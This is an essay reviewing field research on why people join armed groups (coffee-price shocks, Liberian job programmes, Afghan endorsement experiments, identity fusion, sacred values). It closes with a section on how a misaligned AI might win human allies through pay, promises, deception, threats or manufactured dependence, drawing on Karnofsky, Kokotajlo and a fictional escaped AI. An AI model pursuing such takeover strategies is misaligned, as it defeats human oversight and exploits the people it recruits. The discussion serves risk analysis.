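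The survey usefully included both paramilitaries who had deserted and those who had left on their commanders' orders, because the two groups may well remember their reasons for joining differently. It included no civilians, whom Arjona and Kalyvas planned to interview the following year, so it can show how FARC members differ from paramilitaries but not how either group differs from neighbours who did not join.

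The interviewer asked each person an open question about their motives, recorded the answer and sorted it into one of 13 categories. The interviewer then read out the list of categories and asked which had been most important. People could choose more than one. The table shows some of the answers to this last question.

| Reason | ELN | FARC | Paramilitary deserters | Paramilitaries disbanded by their commanders |
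|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of money or goods | 20% | 20% | 26% | 43% |
| Ideology | 19% | 12% | 7% | 13% |
| Revenge | 12% | 6% | 12% | 14% |
| Adventure or fun | 15% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Escape from extreme poverty | 5% | 8% | 4% | 15% |
| Running away from a threat | 7% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Forced to join | 3% | 6% | 8% | 0.5% |

No motive accounts for a majority of any group. Money is the most common motive in almost every group, even among members of the FARC, which did not pay them. *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues, 2015) mentions reports that FARC recruiters lied about pay, and adds that steady meals may have been enough to attract recruits. So a group that pays nothing may still attract people who hope for pay, which Weinstein's account of how poor groups screen out opportunists doesn't allow for. But fewer than 5 per cent in any group had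 been unemployed and looking for work when they joined. Arjona and Kalyvas conclude that neither greed nor grievance explains recruitment well.

Almost nobody in Sierra Leone named money as a motive, while between a fifth and two-fifths did in Colombia. Around half of the CDF named fear, but only about 4 per cent of the Colombians said that they were running from a threat. The wars differed, but the surveys also asked different questions. "Afraid of what would happen if I did not join" is much broader than "running away from a threat", and people may agree to a "promise of money or goods" that someone reads out to them when they would not have raised it themselves. The format also mattered within the Colombian survey, where only 8 per cent picked power from the list as a key motive, though many more had brought it up in their own words. Percentages from different surveys are therefore a poor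 way to decide in which war the security motive was stronger.

Few Colombian former fighters named safety as a motive, even though they had lived in very dangerous places. About half remembered an armed group killing someone in their community in the year before they joined. Their home municipalities had 91 homicides per 100,000 people in 1999, compared with 58 nationally, and 34 per cent of those municipalities had seen a massacre between 1997 and 2000, compared with 10 per cent across the country. Perhaps people who have lived with such danger for years don't think of themselves as having fled it. Danger may also have had little to do with their decision. Neighbours who never joined lived in the same municipalities, so a high murder rate can't explain why only some residents joined.

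Forced recruitment was rare here, at about 5 per cent. Arjona and Kalyvas take the low figure as a sign of honesty, since deserters living on government support had every reason to say that someone had made them fight. The argument is convincing for adults, but less so for people who joined as children, some as young as eight, because a twelve-year-old who followed the guerrillas out of the village may truthfully say that nobody forced him. Among former paramilitaries, 8 per cent of deserters reported forced recruitment, compared with 0.5 per cent of those who left under orders. Forced recruits may be quicker to desert, or men still close to their commanders may prefer not to mention it. Either way, a survey of deserters alone would have found a higher rate of forced recruitment among the paramilitaries.

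### Whoever was already there

The clearest pattern in the Colombian survey is that recruits tended to join whichever armed group already operated where they lived. Only about a tenth came from localities where no armed group had been present the year before. About 85 per cent of those living where only guerrillas operated joined the guerrillas, and about 75 per cent of those living where only paramilitaries operated joined the paramilitaries. Where both operated, recruits split almost evenly among the FARC, the ELN and the paramilitaries. The shares depend partly on how many people the team interviewed from each side, but the contrast between areas is too large for that to explain it.

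On this evidence, armed groups recruit where they already are, and young people join the group they know. Guerrillas had taught close to 60 per cent of the former guerrillas how to use a gun. This helps explain how people join but not much about why. A group that controls a village can protect, threaten, pay and preach to its residents and befriend its teenagers, and each of the five motives would produce the same geographic pattern of recruitment.

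A local group can also recruit in small steps. Of the FARC members, 49 per cent had belonged to a local militia before becoming full-time fighters, as had 31 per cent of the ELN members. More than a quarter of the recruits in every group had thought they were making a small commitment and would soon go home. Like the Nicaraguan courier who drifted into the contras, they had weighed the risk of doing much less than they ended up doing. If a girl agreed to watch the road because a friend asked her, she may truthfully give "friends" as her reason for joining, but that doesn't explain why she was carrying a rifle three years later.

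Later work complicates the claim that a group's local presence decides which side fighters join. Oppenheim and colleagues report that Arjona and Kalyvas, in a further 2011 analysis, still found that fighters on all sides were similarly poor and aggrieved, and that a group's local presence best predicted which side they joined. They also report that Ugarriza and Craig (2013) found that former fighters who favoured left-wing ideas and whose families had supported left-wing parties were much more likely to have been guerrillas than paramilitaries. These findings are compatible if left-wing families tended to live where the guerrillas were strong. Some of those families may have been left-wing because the guerrillas had been there for thirty years, and some fighters surely acquired their political views in the camps.

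### Do stated motives predict what people do later?

Researchers can test a stated motive by checking whether it predicts later behaviour. Someone who joined for a cause should be harder to win over with money than someone who joined for a wage. Oppenheim and colleagues tested this with another Colombian survey, which the foundation Ideas para la Paz ran between February and May 2008. It covered 1,485 people drawn at random from the government's list of former fighters in several regions.

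Oppenheim and colleagues studied the 582 former fighters who had first joined a left-wing guerrilla group. Of these, 506 had deserted to the government's programme, 27 had gone over to the paramilitaries, and the army had captured 49. The captured fighters were the comparison group. If capture in battle is mostly bad luck, they should resemble the guerrillas who were still fighting and could not be interviewed. Oppenheim and colleagues checked that the captured fighters had about as much military training as the others and had operated in similar areas. With only 49 captured fighters, these checks would miss anything but a large difference.

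Each person named one main reason for joining. About 14 per cent chose belief in the group's ideology, and 17 per cent chose economic need. These were the main results:

- Compared with captured fighters, those who joined for ideology were about 84 per cent less likely to have switched to the paramilitaries than those who joined for other reasons.
- Those who joined out of economic need were 3.8 times as likely to have switched.
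- Neither motive made a clear difference to whether people deserted to the government.

One would expect this pattern if stated motives are real, but it depends on very few people. If the 27 switchers had named ideology as often as everyone else, three or four of them would have done so, whereas a reduction of 84 per cent suggests that about one did.

Switching sides may also have changed the motives that fighters reported. A man who left the FARC and fought for its enemies would find it awkward to say afterwards that he had joined the FARC because he believed in it. Saying that he needed the money would explain both decisions. If switchers revised their stories in this way, the motives they reported in 2008 would predict switching even if their beliefs at seventeen had been the same as anyone else's. Oppenheim and colleagues consider the effect of hindsight, and argue that if people tended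 to present their motives as ideological, 17 per cent would not have admitted to economic need. But these respondents had left the guerrillas, and staff from the government's reintegration programme had introduced them to the interviewers, so they might have been embarrassed to admit to ideology instead.

Arjona and Kalyvas's figures suggest the same thing. Among paramilitaries, 7 per cent of deserters named ideology as a motive for joining, against 13 per cent of those who had left with their units. They wonder whether deserters were less committed from the start or became so later. A single survey taken after fighters have left cannot settle this.

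The study's more elaborate findings are hard to trust. Oppenheim and colleagues report strong evidence that ideological recruits left when their units robbed peasants, while economic recruits stayed. This would mean that a group has to behave well to keep its believers. But only 6.5 per cent of the 582 respondents, or about 38 people, said their unit took goods from peasants by force. If ideological recruits were as likely to say so as anyone else, about five of the 38 were ideological recruits. The estimates for this combination include ratios of 41,000 and 171,000, which usually means that some cell in the table is empty or nearly empty.

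The same is true of their finding that political training kept economic recruits loyal. It would support the view, contrary to Weinstein's expectation, that groups can turn people who came for money into committed members. Only about 17 per cent of the 49 captured fighters, or eight people, had joined out of need, and most guerrillas had been to political meetings. The estimate therefore depends on a comparison with the one or two of those eight who had received no training. The idea may well be right, but this survey is too small to support it.

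The result for military pressure is more believable, though it again rests on only 27 switchers. Among guerrillas who had felt heavily besieged by the army, those who joined for ideology were less likely to have gone over to the paramilitaries, and those who joined from need were more likely to. If only safety mattered, besieged fighters should have looked for the safest way out regardless of why they joined. However, their original motive made no difference to whether they deserted to the government, perhaps because giving up the war altogether appealed to everyone.

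Desertion figures cover far more people than surveys do. *Why Rebels Stop Fighting* uses government records from 2002 to 2017, when more than 19,000 members left the FARC, and attributes their departure to the group's decline. It argues that as the organisation weakened, it had fewer selective incentives to offer, its ideology persuaded fewer people, and its threats against deserters became less credible. These changes tend to happen together, so the date a fighter left does not show whether he had lost his belief in the cause, his material rewards or his fear of execution.

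## Economic shocks, field experiments and measures of commitment

Former fighters may misremember why they joined, and they differ from their neighbours in ways that questionnaires don't measure. Researchers can avoid both problems when something changes for some people but not others, for reasons unrelated to who they are. A change in the world price of coffee is one example, because a Colombian farmer cannot influence it. A lottery for places on a training course is another. If 500 men win places and 500 lose, the two groups should be about equally angry and brave on average, and much the same in other ways. If the winners are later less likely to sign up for a war, the course is probably the reason.

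Researchers have learned more from these methods about pay than about harm or belief. There is fairly good evidence that men fight less when they have more to lose by leaving home. Harm and belief are harder to study this way because researchers cannot randomly expose people to massacres or assign them beliefs.

### Coffee and oil prices in Colombia

A rise in commodity prices could affect a civil war in two opposite ways. Coffee takes a great deal of labour to grow, so when its price rises, pickers earn more and give up more by joining an armed group, which should reduce violence. Economists call this the opportunity cost effect. Oil wells employ few people, but they bring money to local governments, which armed groups can rob or extort. When the oil price rises, there is more money to steal, which should increase violence. Economists call this the rapacity effect.

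In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) tested both effects with records of violence in 978 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005. Coffee prices fell by about two-thirds from 1997 to 2003, and Dube and Vargas compared the change in violence in municipalities that grew a lot of coffee with the change in those that grew little or none. If, for example, attacks rose from 10 to 14 a year in coffee municipalities and from 10 to 11 elsewhere, they would attribute one of the four extra attacks to the worsening war and three to the fall in coffee prices. Colombia exports enough coffee that violence there might affect the world price, so they relied on price changes that came from the exports of other producers, such as Brazil and Vietnam.

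They estimate that the price fall led to 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks and 14 per cent more casualties in the average coffee municipality, relative to places without coffee. Wages in coffee municipalities also fell. When oil prices rose, municipal revenue in the oil region grew, and paramilitary attacks increased by about 14 per cent in the average oil municipality. The same pattern held for prices in six other farming and mining sectors. This may help explain why Collier and Hoeffler's result for primary commodities was so fragile, since their measure combined goods whose prices affect violence in opposite ways.

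The coffee result is good evidence that falling wages led to more fighting, but weaker evidence about recruitment, because Dube and Vargas counted attacks, and a commander can order more attacks with the men he already has. If armed groups grew because recruits had become cheaper, the paramilitaries should have grown most, since they paid wages and the FARC did not. Paramilitary attacks rose more, though the difference could be due to chance. Growers in debt may have blamed the government for their losses, and once one armed group had grown, staying out of the war became more dangerous for everyone nearby. The fall in the coffee price can therefore explain why fighting increased in coffee districts even if many of the new recruits did not join for a wage.

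The oil result is even weaker evidence of why ordinary recruits join, because commanders have a reason to take over a town whose government has more money, whatever their men want.

Economists disagree about whether the coffee pattern holds across countries. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman assembled a large dataset of export prices and found no sign that price shocks start civil wars. *Civil war and commodity price shocks* (2020) uses the same dataset to argue that falling prices do start civil wars, in sub-Saharan Africa and in the larger countries of Africa, the Middle East, Latin America and Asia. The disagreement comes from how to weight each commodity. Bazzi and Blattman let a country's export shares change over time. But planters who expect a war may abandon their fields, which would change the shares before any fighting starts, so the measured price shock would partly reflect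 the coming war. Fixed shares avoid this problem, and the case for them seems stronger. With fixed shares, the effect tends to be largest for farm, forestry and fishery products and is not statistically significant for minerals, metals, oil and gas. This would make sense if the two effects in Colombia roughly cancel out for mineral exporters.

### Former fighters in Liberia

A price shock changes many things in a district at once, whereas an experiment can change one man's prospects without changing his neighbour's. Several years after Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, some former fighters were still living off illegal mining or occupying rubber plantations. A charity offered such men several months of residential farm training and counselling, then tools and supplies to start farming. In *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, Blattman and Annan (2016) studied 1,123 of them,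 choosing at random who received an offer.

During the study, a disputed election in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire led to war, and recruiters sought experienced Liberian fighters. Blattman and Annan could therefore ask whether better work at home made men less interested in fighting abroad.

Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted a place were doing more farm work and earning about $12 a month more than they otherwise would have. They spent about a fifth fewer hours on illicit work, though most did not give it up. They also showed less interest in mercenary work in Côte d'Ivoire. Few men in the study went to fight there, so this result is mostly based on the men's own reports of contact with recruiters and willingness to go.

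By accident, some men did not get their tools and supplies and instead expected a cash payment later. These men reduced their illicit and mercenary activities the most, while training without capital appears to have had little effect. The men who had to wait were not chosen by lottery, so this comparison is less secure than the main one, but the result makes sense. Suppose two men could each make $100 by going to war, after allowing for the danger. One received $100 worth of tools last year and can sell them before he leaves, so he loses only what he would have earned with them. The other will get $100 next month if he is still there to collect it, so he loses the full $100 by leaving, which gives him a selective incentive to stay out.

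The Liberian experiment is the clearest evidence that pay affects people's willingness to fight, partly because other motives mattered so little. The war was in another country, so the men were in no danger from it if they stayed in Liberia, and they had much less reason than Ivorians to care who won. They had also fought before. A farmer faces a very different choice when soldiers are burning his village, and an offer of seed and a hoe might not change it.

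### Harm and allegiance in Afghanistan

People in a war zone have good reason to lie to a stranger who asks which side they support. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, used a method that makes it safer to answer honestly. Their interviewers spoke to 2,754 men in 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan, where the Taliban insurgency was strongest. They asked whether the men approved of proposed reforms, such as prison improvements, and never asked directly whether they supported either side. Each man heard, at random, that the Taliban backed the proposal, that the foreign forces backed it, or nothing about who backed it.

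In an endorsement experiment, some men rate a proposal, such as prison reform, and others rate the same proposal after hearing that the Taliban support it. If the first group's average rating is 3.5 out of 5 and the second group's is 3.8, the extra 0.3 comes from sympathy for the Taliban. No single answer reveals a man's sympathies, because someone who gives the proposal a 5 may just care about prisons.

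Lyall and colleagues then compared men who had suffered harm from each side with men who had not. Men who reported harm by the International Security Assistance Force, the NATO-led foreign coalition, supported it less and the Taliban more, but men who reported harm by the Taliban did not support the coalition more. Lyall and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias in favour of one's own group, in which people tend to excuse their own side's acts as mistakes or necessities but take the same acts by outsiders as proof of bad character.

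This finding is hard to explain by safety alone. A villager who wanted only protection should have become more supportive of the Taliban's enemies after the Taliban harmed him. Caution could also explain the finding, since many Afghans expected the foreign troops to leave, but it is unlikely to affect answers to a question about prison reform. The finding fits conviction better, and it suggests that outrage depends on who did the harm as well as how bad it was.

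These findings have two limits. First, the survey randomized which version of a question a man heard, but the harm he suffered in the war was not random. Men who already disliked the coalition may have been more likely to blame it for their losses, and coalition troops probably fought hardest where the Taliban were already popular. Second, the method measures attitudes, which may not match behavior. A man who resented the foreign troops could still have sold them information or stayed out of the fighting, much as farmers in the South Vietnamese village pleased both sides.

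A later trial in the city of Kandahar tested whether aid could change such attitudes. Lyall, Zhou and Imai (2020), in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?*, randomly assigned vocational training, cash, both or neither to 2,597 young people whom aid workers considered at risk of being drawn into the war. Training alone improved livelihoods modestly and had little effect on which side people supported. Cash alone did not raise incomes. It increased support for the government at first, but this soon reversed and left the Taliban slightly more popular than before. People who received both supported the government more for at least eight months.

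The Kandahar and Liberian results both suggest that a single payment does little, and that aid does more when it improves someone's prospects. But the experiments measured different things. In Liberia, the men's prospects changed how willing they were to fight. The Kandahar trial recorded which side people sympathised with, and someone can sympathise with the Taliban but be too busy working as an electrician to help them.

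### Libyan battalions and identity fusion

Pay can make men less willing to fight, but it poorly explains why thousands of Libyan civilians, many of whom had never held a gun, took up arms against Muammar Gaddafi's army in 2011. According to *Libyan bands of brothers show how deeply humans bond in adversity*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers who studied the rebels, their units in Misrata began as groups of three to five men who prayed, slept and fought side by side, and grew into battalions.

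Whitehouse, McQuinn and colleagues (2014), in *Brothers in arms*, surveyed 179 men from four of these battalions as the war was ending. Forty-two had fought on the front line and 137 had done support work. The survey measured identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that a person hardly separates the group's fate from his own. Each man chose from pictures in which a small circle, standing for himself, overlapped to different degrees with a large circle, standing for a group. He counted as fused if he chose the picture with the small circle entirely inside the large one. Each man made this choice for his family, his battalion, other battalions, and Libyans who had backed the revolution without joining a battalion.

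Almost all the men were fused with their families and with both kinds of battalion, but hardly any were fused with the ordinary supporters. Because nearly everyone gave the same answers, Whitehouse and colleagues also asked which group each man felt closest to. About 45 per cent of the frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 per cent of the men in support roles. With only 42 fighters in the sample, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 34 percentage points.

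Even if the gap is real, it has two possible explanations, and the University of Oxford's *Study finds brothers in arms 'bond like family'* (2014) mentions both. Fighting together may have created the bond, or the men who were already closest may have ended up at the front. If combat creates the bond, the bond explains why men stay and take risks but not why they join, because a man cannot join a battalion out of love for comrades he has not yet met.

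Other research supports the view that hardship creates at least some of the bond. *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences* presents a mathematical model of how a readiness to make costly sacrifices for a group could evolve if people cooperate with those who have been through the same experiences. In samples that included military veterans, college fraternity members and football fans, people who had shared painful experiences were, as the model predicted, more fused with their group and more willing to fight and die for it. Much of this evidence relies on people rating their own past suffering, so devoted members may simply remember more of it.

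The bond also seems to weaken. A more recent paper, *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, reports that the effect of a shared ordeal wears off, although theorists have described fusion as almost irreversible. The Misrata survey was taken in the months of victory, so it may have measured the men's devotion at its peak.

Besides shared hardship, people can become fused with a group by coming to believe that they share something biological with it, according to *Fusing concept to theory*, a review of the research for criminologists. Identical twins tend to be more fused with each other than fraternal twins are, and twin type is set at conception, regardless of the twins' views. In experiments, people prompted to think about biological traits they shared with their group became more willing to say they would fight or die for it. A young Abkhaz in 1992 might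 therefore have valued the lives of 93,000 strangers partly because he thought of them as a very large family. Unlike a bond formed in battle, such a belief could exist before the war and lead someone to join.

*Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* argues that fusion can make people more willing to trust outsiders. Fusion therefore need not make them violent, and a strongly fused person may take up arms only when the group seems to be under attack.

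### Sacred values on the Iraqi front

Libyan fighters named their battalions and families in a survey, but the survey did not include a cause as an option. Pacific Standard's *Violent Extremism Isn't Really Motivated by Religion*, a first-person article about fieldwork in Libya, reports that soldiers and rebels in many places say they risk their lives for each other, not for abstract values such as freedom or God. Research in Iraq reached a different conclusion.

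Gómez et al. (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, interviewed 56 men who had fought against the Islamic State (ISIS) near Mosul. Nineteen were Peshmerga, the forces of Iraq's Kurdish region, 17 were Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 belonged to a Sunni Arab militia. The study centres on sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other material benefits. To identify these values, the team looked for this refusal and for people who cared about the value just as much when success seemed distant, ignored easy ways out and resisted pressure from friends to compromise. For most of the Kurds, the values were an independent Kurdistan or "Kurdeity", a sense of shared language, heritage and land. For more than half of the Arab militiamen, it was the unity of Iraq.

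The team then made the men choose between their most important groups and their most important values. Fifty-nine per cent chose at least one value over their family, and 86 per cent chose at least one value over some group. Those who did so scored higher on a scale of willingness to make sacrifices, including fighting and dying. In a similar study of 545 people in Spain, more than 77 per cent chose family.

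The phrase "at least one" makes the Iraqi figures look more decisive than they are. The team compared two groups with two values where possible, so each man made up to four choices. A man with a 40 per cent chance of picking the value each time, independently of his other choices, would have an 87 per cent chance of picking it at least once in four. Similarly, the 59 per cent figure for family is consistent with men choosing their family in nearly two-thirds of comparisons, if each man faced two. The figures are evidence that many fighters would sometimes put a cause first, but not that most usually would.

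Gómez et al. checked the men's stated willingness to sacrifice against one fact about their conduct, whether they had been wounded. The 29 of the 56 who had been wounded expressed more willingness than the rest. This could mean that committed men take more risks, or that being wounded for Kurdistan gives a man more reason to call it sacred. The Peshmerga were both the most often wounded and the most willing to sacrifice, so part of the link may come from differences between the three forces. Puzzlingly, the average for all 56 men was only about 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, though every one of them was already risking his life at the front.

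Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether men weigh danger. Each fighter rated the material strength (men and weapons) and "spiritual" strength of his own side and others. The fighters used "spiritual" to mean inner conviction, whether religious or secular. Someone who cares mostly about surviving should be readier to fight when his side has more men and guns. In several online studies in Spain, relative conviction predicted people's willingness to sacrifice, but relative material strength did not. Among the fighters in Iraq, rated conviction was also related to willingness, but loosely, with a correlation of 0.32 that accounts for about a tenth of the variation between them.

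Gómez et al. see their results as a challenge to the claim that costs and benefits drive decisions in extreme conflicts. The results do count against a narrow version of that claim, in which only money and safety matter. They are compatible with Wood's model, which also treats moral worth as a benefit, as long as some people give it a very large weight. A sacred value would differ from a merely important one in that payment fails to shift it. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues reported randomized experiments on this with about 600 Jewish settlers and more than 500 Palestinian refugees. They described hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many participants considered sacred, such as land or the right of return. Adding money to the deal made those participants angrier and more supportive of violence against it, while a symbolic concession by the other side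 had the opposite effect. These were reactions to imagined deals, but they are the best experimental evidence that people will not trade some convictions for money.

Commitment seems to be strongest when belief and belonging are combined. *Devoted actors* (Atran, Sheikh and Gomez, 2014), a commentary on the Libyan study, describes a survey in a Moroccan community with links to militant jihad. Only people who both felt fused with a family-like group and held Islamic law sacred were, on average, more willing than unwilling to make costly sacrifices. Gómez et al. found a similar pattern in an online study of 816 people in Spain. Among those reminded of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the people most willing to make sacrifices for democracy both felt fused with Spain and held democracy sacred, although this pattern explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. These people were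 civilians answering an online questionnaire, so their answers are weak evidence about fighters on the front line near Mosul.

The best evidence of commitment from that front may be how ISIS fought. At the village of Kudilah, about ninety ISIS fighters faced several hundred opponents, and more than half of the ninety died. One opponent said that they "don't retreat even if the battle is lost". People seeking safety would not fight like that unless retreat were more dangerous, which it may have been, since ISIS was known to execute men who fled.

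### Putting people in danger at random

None of the designs so far includes the danger of staying at home, the central variable in the security account. Testing Kalyvas and Kocher's argument requires knowing what happens when that danger increases, and researchers cannot ethically endanger civilians to find out.

Insults and reminders are the mildest experimental substitutes for wartime violence. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* describes research on young Muslims in Spain in which feeling unjustly treated led people to treat as sacred some values they had not previously been willing to fight and die for. In one experiment, 38 young men of Moroccan origin played a computer game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing the ball to half of them. Those excluded became more willing to fight for causes they had previously cared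 less about. The experiment shows that mistreatment can strengthen conviction, but it doesn't test the effect of fear, because being ignored in a game is not dangerous.

Armies have sometimes exposed civilians to danger almost at random. Russian gunners in Chechnya fired into villages at irregular times and with little regard to who lived there. In 2009 Jason Lyall compared shelled villages with similar unshelled ones and found that insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell by about a quarter. In South Vietnam, American planners used a computer that rounded each hamlet's security score to a whole grade, so nearly identical hamlets could get different grades and very different amounts of bombing. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin found in 2018 that the additional bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity.

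The two results conflict only if one assumes that violence has the same effect everywhere. Kalyvas and Kocher explain the difference by the Vietcong's frequent ability to protect villagers, which the Chechen rebels lacked. This fits, but so do other explanations, since the wars also differed in terrain, weapons and who was doing the bombing. Neither study counted recruits, so more attacks near a bombed hamlet could come from frightened villagers, furious villagers or outside units that moved in because local government had collapsed.

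Researchers could ethically randomise protection instead. Suppose an aid agency has enough money to help families leave for a safer town in 50 of 100 threatened villages, and draws the 50 by lot. If fear is the main reason people join the rebels, recruitment should fall sharply in the chosen villages. If conviction is the main reason, some people will send their children to the town and join the rebels anyway. The trial would miss the people who start rebellions, because they commit themselves before any agency arrives, and it would depend on armed groups not punishing villages for letting people leave.

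## Which motives a misaligned AI could use, and which it would face

No AI system has fought for control of a population, so there is no direct evidence of why people would join one. Some writers expect a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, to look for human allies. Civil wars offer an analogy for what might draw people to its side or turn them against it, but a loose one, because every armed group that researchers have studied consisted of people.

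### Why an AI might want human allies

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky asks whether AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if they worked together. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Unlike rebels, these AIs would not need people to make up their numbers. But humans could switch off their servers, so Karnofsky expects them to look for a safe base, which human allies could rent in their own names.

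He thinks AIs could win allies through manipulation, deception, or threats, or by sincerely telling people that the AIs will probably end up in charge and "we'll treat you better when we do". Threats are coercion, and the promise of better treatment is a reward. People an AI has deceived have not joined a side, because joining means knowingly helping.

*Some thoughts on AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* points out that Karnofsky assumes the AIs can coordinate smoothly. If they couldn't, they would have a collective action problem of their own. Each copy might leave the risk to the others, and some might warn their owners.

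Daniel Kokotajlo looked for precedents in the European conquests of the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Kokotajlo writes that the allies Cortés gained on his march resented Aztec rule. Many other cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, some tried to stay neutral, and some joined Cortés and later abandoned him. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties and subjugated their allies too.

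Kokotajlo concludes that we should imagine a war between humans and "humans-with-AI-advisers", in which the advisers end up ruling. On his account, Spain's allies already had a grievance against the Aztecs, so they did not need to believe in Spain. An AI that advised one side in an existing conflict could similarly benefit from that side's grievances, and many of its supporters might think they were fighting for their own people.

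Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. A reader objected that European diseases explain most of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo replied that disease probably helped in Mexico and Peru, but not in the Indian Ocean, where the Portuguese commander Afonso also relied on local allies. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. The objection weakens his explanation of why the Spanish won more than his account of the alliances, since Cortés had gained local allies before smallpox spread. But the story of a few commanders is poor evidence of what motivated 100,000 warriors, some of whom may have had no choice.

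*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a much darker scenario. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a fictional AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and gets human help by befriending lonely people, hiring intermediaries, bribing researchers and running scams. Few of these people seem to know what they are helping, so Sable relies mostly on deception and pay, and it has no party of supporters who want it to win.

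Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI would necessarily need human help. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. The story could have skipped from Sable's first night to superintelligence, leaving out the chapter in which people help it. If they are right, human motives matter only while an AI is too weak to manage without people.

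*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and fiction where readers would expect evidence. Collier's *More Was Possible* calls it less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing and full of examples that don't quite make sense. Yudkowsky and Soares present only the story's ending as a prediction, and its details as illustrations. The story can suggest what to look for, but it isn't evidence of how people would respond to a real Sable, because the writers decided how every character responds.

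### Making neutrality dangerous

The security motive would work in an AI's favour only if staying neutral were seriously dangerous and joining the AI's side were safer. An AI could not easily bring about either condition.

A misaligned AI could attack neutral people itself, but those who then gave in would be acting under coercion, and many would hate it for the attacks. The danger could also come from the AI's opponents. Suppose a government knows that an AI has human helpers but can't identify them, so it arrests everyone who has had long conversations with the system. Nearly all of them would be innocent, and staying neutral would not have protected them, just as it doesn't protect villagers from indiscriminate shelling.

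Protection would be harder for an AI to offer. Software might warn people of raids, as guerrillas do, but shelter and food require land, vehicles and people. Karnofsky imagines AIs getting these by making a deal with a government, or by building a base so well armed that states hesitate to attack it. At that point, an AI could offer the kind of protection the Vietcong offered some villagers. Before that, an AI that provoked reprisals would expose helpers it couldn't defend, and Kalyvas and Kocher expect civilians in that position to flee or go over to the stronger side.

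The security motive would therefore become useful to an AI only after it had won territory or a state ally by other means. It could hardly explain why the AI's first helpers joined, just as it hardly explains why the founders of most rebellions started them.

One part of the Sable story comes closer to a security motive. Sable causes a plague, and people then depend on another version of the same AI for treatment. Nobody can escape the plague by moving to a safer town, and one side controls the cure. In a civil war, a group in that position could treat its supporters and leave everyone else to die. But in the story, patients don't know who caused the plague, and they can get treatment without taking Sable's side. Their dependence still protects Sable, because switching it off would kill patients.

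### Pay and promises

A misaligned AI could pay people to help it without controlling territory or earning their trust. AI agents already hire people for small jobs. *AI bots are hiring humans now*, an opinion article in The Blaze, describes RentAHuman.ai, a website where AI agents post tasks such as collecting a package or attending an event, and people bid to do them, often for cryptocurrency. One listing offered a dollar for following a social media account. These workers aren't joining a side, and most of the tasks seem harmless, but they show that some people will take instructions from software for very little money.

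Evidence from civil wars suggests that people who help for money are easy to recruit but hard to keep. Weinstein expects groups that pay immediately to attract opportunists, and Colombian guerrillas who had joined out of economic need seem to have switched sides more readily than others. Governments have more money than almost any rebel group and could offer a reward and a pardon to anyone who reported an AI's base.

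But an AI might not need loyalty. A guerrilla commander wants men who will stay for years and hold their ground under fire, whereas someone who rents out a building has given most of his help once he signs the contract. Paid recruits' lack of loyalty would matter less to a side that needed a few brief, safe favours than to one that needed an army. It would matter more once the work became dangerous or the helpers had secrets to sell.

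Promises of later reward could buy longer service, but people have to believe them. In an AI's case, Tullock's equation needs one more term, q, the chance that the AI keeps its word:

Gain from helping ≈ p × q × R − (1 − p) × P

Suppose someone thinks the AI's chance of winning, p, is 60 per cent, and values the promised reward, R, at 100 and the penalty its helpers suffer if it loses, P, at 80. If he is sure that the AI will keep its promise, helping is worth 60 − 32, or 28. If he thinks there is only a one in four chance that it will, helping is worth 15 − 32, a loss of 17. For helping to be worthwhile, he would need to think the AI more likely than not to keep its promise, even though he already expects it to win.

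Villagers could judge a rebel's promise by his family, his past and what he had done in the next valley. People would have much less evidence for judging an AI's promise, and Cortés's treatment of his allies is a discouraging precedent. Karnofsky expects victorious AIs to run the world according to whatever goals they happen to have, which might have nothing to do with what humans value. Anyone who agrees should put q close to zero. A promise would therefore work best on people who are least worried about misaligned AI, or who don't think the system in question is misaligned.

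### People who want an AI to win

Conviction could favour an AI because some people are attached to a particular system and others believe that AI has rights or ought to succeed humanity.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez reviewed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and other sites whose owners appeared to have been drawn into intense relationships with chatbot characters. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes how such characters call themselves and the user a "dyad", and how users post text the chatbot has written or carry messages between chatbots. In about 30 per cent of cases where such a character developed, it went on to start a project with the user, often to spread or preserve the character. Some users saw what was happening, and one joked that they were serving as "copy and paste bots".

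The 30 per cent is a share of relationships that had already become unusual, so it doesn't measure how common such relationships are. People who post about their chatbots are also easier to find than people who don't. Copying text into a forum takes almost no effort, so these cases show attachment and a willingness to do small favours. On Petersen's scale of resistance, this would be low-risk opposition at most.

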